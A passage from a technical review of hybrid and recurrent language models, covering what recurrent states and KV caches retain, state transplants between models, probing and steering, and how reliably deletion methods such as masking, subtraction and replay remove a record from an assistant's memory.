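The division is less clear in larger Falcon models. Falcon-H1-34B answered in the right language 41 per cent of the time with the state alone and 25 per cent with the cache alone. The cache preserved the persona better than the state did. In the swap, the language followed the state in only about 72 per cent of trials. Kimi-Linear-48B, by contrast, behaved much like the small Qwen model. The dictionary value followed the cache in every model.

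### Words that were never in the list

Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a memory test from psychology to find out what the state does preserve about a list. They put words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore" in the context and asked each model whether the exact word "sleep" was among them. People often remember "sleep" even though it was not listed. As controls, they also asked about an unrelated absent word and a word that was in the list. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

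| Model and record kept | Unrelated absent word | Associated absent word | Word in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, both | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, state only | 10% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, both | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, state only | 0% | 45% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, cache only | 1% | 5% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-4B could distinguish listed words from unrelated ones using the recurrent state alone, but the state gave little help in distinguishing listed words from close associates. The state evidently retained the subject of the list much better than the exact words.

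A second test used compound words, asking whether a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight" also contained "sunlight". With the state alone, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent when the list contained only a word with the first part and 5 per cent when it contained only a word with the second. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses how they fit together. This evidence is weaker, because the model recognised compounds that were in the list only 53 per cent of the time, and in Qwen3.5-27B lists with only one of the parts produced as many false answers as lists with both. "Sunlight" is also close in meaning to both listed words, so some of the errors may be of the same kind as those with "sleep".

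### Is a half-reset model a fair test?

Cache and state normally develop together, so a model with only one of them is in a condition that did not occur in training. Some of the collapse could come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. Afendulev and colleagues raise this objection and respond with the swap, in which the cache and state both come from real, well-formed contexts. The same division appears there.

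The reply works well for output language, which followed the state even though the cache contained a different instruction. It is less convincing for retrieval. In the swap, both contexts had a dictionary with a value for the same key, so the result shows only that the model uses the cache when the two disagree. The half-reset test is the only one that checks what the model could retrieve from the state if the cache didn't contain the value.

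Other experiments support the view that retrieval depends on attention, though they too disable part of the model. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers of the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval fell to zero. Keeping 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

Discarding the recurrent state after the model has read the context leaves the recurrent layers' earlier contributions in the cached keys and values, so these results don't show that attention works without those layers.

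### Transplanting a private rule

Fu and colleagues used transplants to test whether private instructions in the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B affect later decisions. They invented 32 users and wrote versions of each user's history that differed only in the rule for answering the command VERIFY. The four possible rules gave 12 ordered pairs of histories per user, or 384 pairs. For each pair, they replaced the recurrent state of one history (the source) with that of the other (the donor) before the model processed the command, and left the source's KV cache in place. They measured how much the swap shifted the output from the source's answer toward the donor's.

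| What they copied from the donor | Mean shift towards the donor's answer, in logits | Pairs that shifted that way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the source's own state) | 0.000 | 0 of 384 |
| All 18 recurrent layers | +1.811 | 384 of 384 |
| The last six recurrent layers | +1.756 | 384 of 384 |
| All recurrent layers and the convolution state | +1.811 | 384 of 384 |

A shift of 1.811 multiplies the odds of the donor's answer against the source's by about six. The model may still give the source's answer, because that answer may have started far ahead and the source's rule was still in the cache. The shift was 2.275 when the command came straight after the private history and 1.587 when 24 turns about public matters came in between, so the rule still had an effect after those turns.

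Transplanting the states of the last six layers reproduced 97 per cent of the effect, so those layers are nearly sufficient to shift the answer. They may not be necessary, because Fu and colleagues did not transplant the first twelve layers alone. Doing so might also shift the answer, since changing a lower layer's state alters everything the layers above it compute from then on.

In Granite-4.0-H-350M, the shift was much larger, at +7.47 logits over 96 pairs. But the researchers swapped the states after the command in this model, as in their Granite probes, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

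### Why a probe finds what the model can't retrieve

Fu and colleagues' probes identified a user's private condition from a small sample of the recurrent state, while the hybrid models tested by Afendulev and colleagues retrieved nothing from their own recurrent states. The two tests differed greatly in difficulty, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

A probe only has to choose among a few labels, and it learns from hundreds of labelled histories which numbers to combine, from any head and layer. The model has to produce a query that matches the stored key, in the right head, and then turn the result into one word from a vocabulary of about 250,000. The list experiment shows the same gap within a single model. Qwen3.5-4B could recognise a listed word from its state 98 per cent of the time, but could not name the word at a given position.

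The scoring also widens the gap. A model that named a random item from the list would be right between 60 and 150 times in 600 attempts, because the lists had only 4 to 10 items. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model was not choosing among the listed items. Perhaps it replied that it had seen no list. Exact matching counts such a reply as a failure, even if the right item's logit was higher than the other items' logits. For their transplants, Fu and colleagues measured logits, which can reveal an influence too weak to determine the answer.

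Whether the model uses what its state carries also depends on the kind of information. The model does use the prescribed language, a specific fact of about four bits (one of 18 options). But the language affects every token the model writes, so it helps if the recurrent layers keep it in a form they can use continuously. A dictionary value matters only if someone asks for it, and in a hybrid model attention can then fetch it. The VERIFY rule is somewhere between the two, because it is a specific instruction that also governs how the model responds.

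Afendulev and colleagues limit their claim to what each record makes the model do, and say that either record may also contain the other kind of information. A direct test would probe the recurrent state, have the model answer from that state alone, and score a transplant by the logits of the competing values, all with the same model and the same facts.

### Models without attention

A purely recurrent model can retrieve facts from earlier text only through its state. Such models do retrieve them, though less reliably as the text gets longer. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) reports the same pattern in Gated DeltaNet. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) shows that recall also depends heavily on the type of item. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet model with 340 million parameters recalled a word in 99.6 per cent of cases, a number in 38.4 per cent and a UUID, a long random identifier,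 in 0.4 per cent. A softmax attention model of the same size scored at least 93 per cent on each.

The zero result for hybrids therefore can't be a property of recurrent states in general. Qwen3.5-4B also uses Gated DeltaNet layers, and such layers can learn to handle dictionaries and lists well beyond the small ones it failed on. The most likely explanation is that hybrids learn to use attention for retrieval instead.

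An experiment by Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, fits this account. They converted a transformer into a hybrid, keeping only the attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and training recurrent heads to replace the rest. In a model with a billion parameters, keeping ten attention heads, 2 per cent of the total, preserved over 95 per cent of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. Keeping those heads also let them make the recurrent state eight times smaller with little loss in performance, which suggests that large states had been making up for missing retrieval.

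Results about a hybrid model's state should therefore not be assumed to hold for a purely recurrent model, or vice versa. In the attention-free Mamba-2 models studied by Yarden and colleagues, for instance, changing the gates when a number was written to the state determined whether the model could later retrieve it.

### Removing one direction leaves the copies

So far the interventions have replaced large parts of the memory. A natural next step is to remove only the direction that a probe uses and see whether the model gets worse. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the edit turns a vector h into

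h − (h·w) w

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can mislead. Suppose a model writes the same fact y into both coordinates of a vector, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe, or the model itself, can still read the fact from the second coordinate. If the model was using the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the fact is still there. So neither steady performance nor a collapse shows whether the model depends on the fact.

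The experiments used small sequence tasks, including parity (tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even) and counting how deeply brackets are nested. All the edits changed the residual stream, not the recurrent state itself. In a fine-tuned Mamba model with 130 million parameters, removing the probe's direction had no clear effect on parity at any layer. But when Jiang copied the full vector at layer 22 from a clean run into a corrupted one, at a single position, this restored 97.5 per cent of the difference in logits. For brackets the figure was 98.4 per cent.

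The two results are compatible, because the information was spread over many directions. Jiang repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction and trained another on what was left. Deleting 256 directions found in this way removed 89 per cent of the Mamba model's accuracy above chance on parity, while deleting 256 random directions removed 1.3 per cent. The erasure was still incomplete, since new probes could usually find some of the information afterwards.

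By contrast, Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of one small Mamba model, and the model still solved the task even though a new probe could do no better than guessing. The model evidently did not need what the probes had been reading at that layer, unless the information survived in a form that no linear probe can detect.

The recovery of about 98 per cent doesn't show where the model worked out the answer. Layer 22 is the second to last of 24, and the patch replaced the entire vector at that position, including nearly everything that determines the output there, so high recovery is to be expected. The layer where a probe is most accurate doesn't show where the model worked out the answer either. On brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing its direction lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points, while the same edit at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3.

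An investigator who removes a fact's direction from a recurrent state should train a new probe on the edited states. If the new probe can still recover the fact, the edit has not removed it, whether or not the model's output changes.

### Different heads with similar effects

Localising a function to particular heads has a similar weakness. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied the "state sink", their term for Mamba models' use of unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text. The large step sizes make these tokens strongly influence the state. The name comes from the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the first token.

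In Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the researchers selected 254 heads whose step sizes responded specifically to the beginning-of-text marker. They also selected 254 heads by ranking activation, and only 13 heads were in both sets. They silenced each set and measured how much worse the model predicted text than after silencing random heads. They did the same in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the sets shared 11 heads. The table gives the extra loss in nats.

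| Model and tokens predicted | Marker-specific heads | Most active heads | Marker-specific, without shared heads | Most active, without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

If the researchers had tested only one set, either would have looked like the source of the effect. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe finds "a circuit, not the circuit". The last two columns support a narrower claim. In every row, at least one set still does damage without the shared heads, so those few heads can't explain everything. But both sets do so only in the last row. In the other rows, one set's effect comes from the heads it shares with the other.

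Silencing the marker-specific heads in this model, or the marker-specific channels in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model, also stopped the model from retrieving an item hidden in 1,024 tokens. Success fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none in both models. Silencing equally active heads without the specific response did no harm in Mamba-2, but silencing other equally active channels in Mamba-1 was just as destructive. This control suggests that retrieval in Mamba-1 also depends on more than one group of channels, although the researchers did not find the same problem of competing sets for its start-of-text prediction.

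The step sizes used to identify the heads explained little of the damage from silencing them. Changing the step sizes directly in the Mamba-2 models altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats for silencing the heads' output. However, the edit was incomplete because it left a learned constant in place, so the heads could still write to the state.

### Steering before WriteSAE

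If the state controls how a model responds, an investigator should be able to change the response by adding something to it. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried this two years before WriteSAE, with the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV-v5. They averaged the states from prompts that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average from prompts that showed its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference to the state:

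S + m × (mean S with the behaviour − mean S without it)

For example, they took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it just before RWKV-v5 began a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. One addition was enough because the model carries its state forward, whereas the usual steering method adds a vector to the layer outputs at every token. On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as willingness to be corrected, combining the two methods worked only slightly better than using one alone, probably because steering the outputs already changes the state. The French example agrees with the later finding that hybrids carry their output language in the recurrent state, but it is only one story.

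Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied selected activations by two or five instead of adding a direction. They report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. Their evidence that the choice of activations matters is weaker. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba model, the selection procedure identified 668 of 768 coordinates in one layer as sensitive, too many to be a narrow bottleneck. On an instruction-following benchmark, steering the chosen coordinates left accuracy unchanged at 72.5 per cent, while steering random coordinates lowered it to 67.0. The 768 coordinates also match the width of the model's layer outputs, not the dimensions of its recurrent state.

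### Moving a state to a larger model

A transplant can even cross from one model to another. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) let Qwen3.5-4B read the first 4,096 tokens of a book and passed its memory to Qwen3.5-9B, which then predicted the next 64 tokens without having read the earlier text. The two models have different weights, but their recurrent states have the same shape, with 24 layers of 32 matrices. Villani translated the KV cache with a fitted linear map. The table shows the average prediction loss over 64 books.

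| What the 9B model had to work with | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| The text itself | 2.161 |
| Translated cache, recurrent state copied unchanged | 2.291 |
| Translated cache, translated recurrent state | 2.368 |
| Translated cache only | 3.115 |
| Nothing | 3.246 |
| Translated cache and state from a different book | 3.316 |

Adding the translated recurrent state to the cache lowered the loss by 0.747 nats, and the loss fell for every book. As a control, Villani shuffled the memories among the books, which made predictions slightly worse than having no memory. The 9B model was therefore using what the 4B model had recorded about each book, not just benefiting from a memory that looked normal.

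The shuffle replaced both the cache and the recurrent state, so it can't show which carried the information about the book. The comparison with the cache alone has the half-reset problem, because it leaves the recurrent layers with no state. It also adds the convolution state and the recurrent matrices at the same time. Giving the 9B model the right book's cache with another book's recurrent state would separate the cache's contribution from the recurrent state's.

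In a second experiment on web documents, Villani added a small trained correction to the translated cache and copied state. The 9B model then had a loss of 1.989, better than the 2.042 of the 4B model that had read the text, and not far from the 1.913 the 9B model achieved when it read the text itself. All these tests used teacher forcing, so they don't show how well the model would write on its own.

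Copying the recurrent state unchanged worked better than translating it, even though the translated matrices were closer to the ones the 9B model would have produced itself (relative error of 0.50, versus 0.67 for the plain copy). The translation may have reduced errors in directions the 9B model seldom reads while adding errors in directions it uses.

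## Check whether a deleted record is still in the state

A user tells an assistant about a diagnosis, moves on to other subjects, and later asks it to forget that one statement. Someone then has to check that the statement is gone. If the assistant doesn't mention the diagnosis again, that is weak evidence of deletion, because a fact can remain in the recurrent state long after the subject has changed. Fu and colleagues could still identify a private condition in the state 24 turns later.

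The natural way to check a deletion is to compare the edited memory with the never-stored reference, which is the memory the model would have built from the same conversation without the statement. An investigator can produce this reference by removing the statement from the conversation and running the model on the rest with the same weights, numerical precision and division of the text into chunks. If the two memories differ, the deletion was not exact.

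### Removing a statement from a KV cache

In a KV cache, software can find the statement's own entries and remove them. Ramesh (2026) tested this in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* on Gemma 3, an attention-based Google model, after adding a component that records which entries belong to which exchange. In one conversation, a user said their mortgage pre-approval was $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. When told to forget the update, the model still answered $400,000. After the software removed the update's entries, the model answered $350,000, as it did when it had never read the update.

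Across 96 conversation histories, the model revealed the deleted answer in 54 after it was told to forget and in 15 after the entries were removed. It also gave that answer in 13 histories when it had never stored the exchange, because it can sometimes guess an answer or infer it from the remaining text.

Removing the statement's entries still leaves a trace, because the model computed the later entries while it could attend to the statement. Exact erasure therefore requires recomputing every later entry, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVEraser*. Their faster method replaces the statement's entries with learned ones that steer the model towards the answers it would have given without the statement. It worked almost perfectly on simple retrieval from texts of up to 32K tokens. But in 100 tests where the deleted passage contained an instruction to pick the wrong tool, the model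 still picked that tool 14 times.

A different architecture can avoid the problem. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, encode each block of text independently, so deleting a block's entries leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. Their models' perplexity ranged from 4.7 per cent lower to 2.8 per cent higher than that of comparable transformers.

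A recurrent state has no individual entry to delete, so the obvious alternative is to measure what a statement added to the state and subtract that later. In a separate study from September 2026, Ramesh worked out when this succeeds.

### When subtraction reaches the reference

The update rules from plain addition to Kimi Delta Attention all have the form

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Uₜ

where Aₜ is what the token does to the old state and Uₜ is what it writes. Under the gated delta rule, for example, Aₜ is αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) and Uₜ is βₜvₜkₜᵀ. The never-stored reference follows the same rule, but its later keys, values and gates may differ:

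S′ₜ = S′ₜ₋₁A′ₜ + U′ₜ

Let Dₜ be the difference Sₜ − S′ₜ. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁Aₜ + Eₜ

Eₜ = S′ₜ₋₁(Aₜ − A′ₜ) + (Uₜ − U′ₜ)

The first term carries the existing difference forward. Eₜ is a new difference, which arises because token t updates the two states differently. If the statement ends at token s, then at a later token T the total difference is

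D_T = DₛAₛ₊₁…A_T + (Eₛ₊₁Aₛ₊₂…A_T + … + E_T)

Dₛ is the difference between the two states just after the model has read the statement. The product DₛAₛ₊₁…A_T is that difference carried forward through the later updates. Subtracting this product leaves the sum in brackets, so the result equals the reference only if the later differences cancel or are all zero.

Subtracting the footprint can fail, as an example with a one-number state shows. Suppose the state is 2 with the statement and 1 without it, so the footprint is 1. The next token has a decay gate of zero, which clears the old state, and the model then writes 3 with the statement or 1 without it. The footprint carried forward is now zero, so subtracting it leaves the state at 3 instead of 1. The error remains because the statement changed what the model wrote afterwards, even though its direct contribution to the state is gone.

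Subtracting the carried-forward footprint can make the error larger. If the footprint is 3 and the later differences add up to −2, the state is off by 1 before the subtraction and by 2 after it.

Later differences are hard to avoid in a deep model because, above the first layer, the model computes keys, values and gates from vectors that already contain what lower layers retrieved about the statement. Young's formula for an inserted WriteSAE entry avoided this problem because the edit changed only one head, whereas a statement in the text affects every layer.

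Subtraction does work in a simple memory whose keys depend only on each fact's content. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes such a memory, which adds up key-value pairs. Subtracting one fact's writes reduced recall of that fact from 82.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected by chance, while recall of the other four facts stayed at about 84 per cent.

### What each update rule requires

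Even carrying the footprint forward correctly takes different records for different rules.

| Update rule | How the saved footprint changes | What the investigator must record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | It stays the same. | The footprint |
| Decay | Each column shrinks by the product of its later gates. | The footprint and the gates |
| Delta rule, with or without decay | Later keys erase parts of it and mix its columns. | The footprint and all later keys, gates and write strengths |

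A footprint with one row, (1, 0), shows the mixing. Suppose the next token halves the first column and has key (0.71, 0.71) and write strength 1/2. Decay turns the footprint into (1/2, 0). The delta rule then subtracts half of the footprint's component along the key. That half is (1/8, 1/8), so the result is (3/8, −1/8). Rescaling each column separately cannot turn the original 0 into −1/8, so a record of the gates is not enough to compute the footprint.

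Ramesh checked these requirements in Kimi Linear, the hybrid with 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 of latent attention. When both states received the same later keys, values and gates, the carried-forward footprint matched the true difference to within 0.0006 per cent.

Subtraction did much worse with the keys, values and gates that the model would have produced without the statement. After about 180 further tokens, the statement accounted for a median difference of 15.0 per cent of the state's size, and subtracting its footprint left 12.6 per cent. The difference did not reach zero in any of the 36 comparisons.

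Longer texts gave the same result. The median difference was 30.8 per cent immediately after the statement and 4.5 per cent after 4,096 more tokens. Subtracting the carried-forward footprint at that point only reduced the difference to 4.4 per cent. Subtracting the original footprint, without adjusting it for the later updates, raised the difference from 4.5 to 27.5 per cent.

### Four ways to forget a record

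Ramesh then tested how well different deletion methods hide a record from someone who questions the model. Each of 40 test conversations contained a synthetic administrative record with a distinctive code, such as a shipping or laboratory code, along with three records to keep. Another 128 or 1,024 tokens followed the target record. The four main methods were:

- **Instruction.** The user tells the model to forget the record and treat it as absent.
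- **Masking.** The software stops later tokens from attending to the record's cache entries, but leaves the recurrent state unchanged.
- **Masking with subtraction.** The software also subtracts the carried-forward footprint from the recurrent matrices.
- **Replay.** The software restores a checkpoint from before the record and processes the remaining conversation again.

Ramesh asked the model for each code directly. Ramesh also simulated an attacker who has a candidate code and wants to know whether it appeared in the conversation. The attacker averages the log probabilities the model gives that code after each of three fixed prompts. A high average suggests that the code appeared in the conversation.

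The AUC measures how well these scores separate edited memories from never-stored ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edited memory scores higher than a randomly chosen never-stored one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every edited memory scores higher than every never-stored one. The lift in the table is how much the record raises the code's log probability per token over the reference.

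| Method | Exact codes returned | Lift in nats per token | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 of 40 | 3.240 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | 33 of 40 | 3.121 | 1.000 |
| Masking | 0 of 40 | 0.486 | 0.740 |
| Masking with subtraction | 0 of 40 | 0.018 | 0.519 |
| Replay | 0 of 40 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The instruction was nearly useless. Masking stopped every exact answer, but each token of the right code was still about 1.6 times as likely as in the reference (a lift of 0.486). The attacker clearly did better than guessing against masking, with a 95 per cent interval for the AUC of 0.695 to 0.809.

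A practical attacker also needs a cut-off for deciding that the code was present. Ramesh chose one using 40 separate conversations. This cut-off flagged 12 of the 40 masked memories, but also 3 of the 40 never-stored ones. With so few conversations, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, so the AUC is the more reliable result.

Subtraction without masking left all 40 codes retrievable, as expected in a hybrid that retrieves facts mainly through attention. In an earlier example, the model still returned a hospital ward code after Ramesh had set every recurrent matrix to zero. Subtraction mattered only once masking had blocked direct attention to the record. It then removed nearly all of the lift, although on average it left about 70 per cent of the difference between the recurrent states. Most of that remaining difference evidently had little effect on these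 three prompts.

Replay matched the reference in all 80 conversations, including the 40 used to set the cut-off. Ramesh compared 80 arrays from the recurrent layers, 14 from the attention caches and the scores for every possible next token, and found no differences. A deterministic model should produce identical results when it processes the same tokens from the same starting point. The test is still useful because an incomplete checkpoint, such as one without the convolution states, would fail it.

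None of the methods damaged the three records the model was supposed to keep. The model returned all 120 of their codes exactly in every condition.

### What replay costs

The time replay takes depends mainly on how much text follows the deleted record. In a conversation with 128 records, reprocessing the text after the oldest record took 6.70 seconds, compared with 6.77 for a complete rebuild. The newest record had nothing after it to reprocess. Replay took 3.49 seconds on average across nine positions of the deleted record.

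Each checkpoint of the recurrent and convolution states took 41.4 MiB, whatever the length of the conversation. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage, but the model then has to reprocess some text from before the deleted record.

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| At every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| At every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s (estimate) |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s (estimate) |

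Serving systems already save checkpoints, but not necessarily at the points needed for deletion. SGLang saves one every 8,192 tokens by default, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026). *FrontierReplay* saves them at places such as the ends of conversation turns, which would suit deletion better. Its checkpoints take 49.1 MiB for Qwen3.5-9B and 66.9 MiB for Falcon-H1-7B, and a 32 GiB memory budget holds only 105 to 208 of them. The system also has to discard any checkpoint saved after the deleted record, because the record influenced it.

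*FrontierReplay* can also rebuild a state from logged keys, values and gates, with between a sixth and a thirty-seventh of the usual computation per token. This could recover a missing checkpoint from just before the record. It can't replace replaying the later text through the model, because the model computed the logged keys, values and gates for that text after reading the record.

Subtraction is no more efficient either. Carrying the footprint forward in Kimi Linear required a log of 481 KiB per token, which outgrew a checkpoint after about 88 tokens. Applying the log took 9.4 milliseconds per token in Ramesh's implementation, compared with 1.32 milliseconds for processing the text again. Combining the two methods did not help much, as 56 per cent of the original difference remained after recomputing the first half of the later text exactly and using subtraction for the rest.

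Replay can also correct a record. In 12 tests, Ramesh restored the checkpoint, inserted a new version of the record and processed the rest again. The model returned the new value every time and never the old one, and its memory matched that of a model that had read the corrected version from the start.

### Other models

These experiments used Kimi Linear with its weights rounded to 8 bits, but the rounding did not cause subtraction to fail. In eight conversations with the original 16-bit weights, subtraction still left between 65 and 82 per cent of the difference, more than 20,000 times the numerical error that Ramesh measured.

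The results in Qwen3.5-4B were similar. Ramesh tested 32 records, each with a short and a long continuation, and replay matched the reference in all 64 cases. In the three recurrent layers examined, subtraction left an average of 52 per cent of the difference after the short continuations and 58 per cent after the long ones.

Ramesh also wrote down predictions for three more models before testing them, and all the predictions held. Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1 use scalar decay, so the gates were enough to carry the footprint forward. RWKV-7 needed the full matrix calculation, as a delta-rule model does. In all three models, the record also changed the later updates, so subtraction did not reach the reference.

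The correction lowered the probability of the deleted fact much more in Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, which have no attention cache, than in Kimi Linear. After the longest continuation tested, the fact was less likely than if the model had never seen it, by a median of 0.23 nats per token in Mamba-2 and 0.30 in RWKV-7. An attacker with a reference model could treat an unusually low probability as a sign of deletion. In Falcon-H1, which has a cache, the correction reduced the lift only from 0.80 to 0.77. This comparison doesn't prove that the cache made the difference, because the correction also left other parts of the models' memory unchanged, such as the convolution states.

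### Silence, detectability and equality

These experiments measure three outcomes. Masking kept the model from revealing the code, but the attacker could still detect it. Masking with subtraction made the code hard to detect, but the state still differed from the reference. A service that promises deletion should therefore specify which outcome it has tested.

A record that a model never mentions can still strongly influence what it does. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave agents built on ordinary transformers a preference against one of two similar providers, then revoked it. An agent that had never received the preference avoided that provider 32 per cent of the time. An agent told to forget the preference avoided the provider every time and never mentioned the reason. In separate tests with private facts, asking the agent what it had been told to forget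 recovered the fact in 87 to 100 per cent of cases.

A low AUC can also be misleading if it pools scores from different records. In the Gemma experiment, Ramesh pooled the scores of 16 records and obtained an AUC of 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The AUC for each record separately was above 0.5 in all 16 cases, with a median of 0.67. Pooling can hide a consistent shift within each record because some codes are easier to predict than others. The 0.519 for masking with subtraction in Kimi Linear is also a pooled figure, so it may understate what an attacker could learn about a particular record.

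The attack used only three fixed prompts, so a more flexible attacker might detect more. The attacker also needed a candidate code and access to the model's probabilities, so someone who sees only the written answers might detect less. The 40 conversations were synthetic and came from a few templates. A single author at the company Vy Labs carried out the study.

Equality with the reference is a stronger result because it doesn't depend on the choice of questions, though it still depends on what the reference leaves out. Ramesh removed the record and left all later messages unchanged. If the assistant had replied "I'm sorry to hear about your diagnosis", both the replay and the reference would still contain the diagnosis.

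When Yao and colleagues removed only a fact's own entries from the cache, the agent still revealed the fact in up to 93 per cent of episodes. They attribute this to later entries that the model had computed while attending to the fact. But leakage fell to zero when they also removed the replies, summaries and plans derived from the fact, so explicit copies probably explain much of the leakage.

Their own version of replay therefore regenerates the affected replies and summaries. They prove that, in the worst case, any exact method has to recompute every step starting with the one where the fact first appeared. Their reference is closer to a conversation in which the agent never learned the fact, but it still keeps the user's later messages, some of which the user might have written only in response to the original replies.
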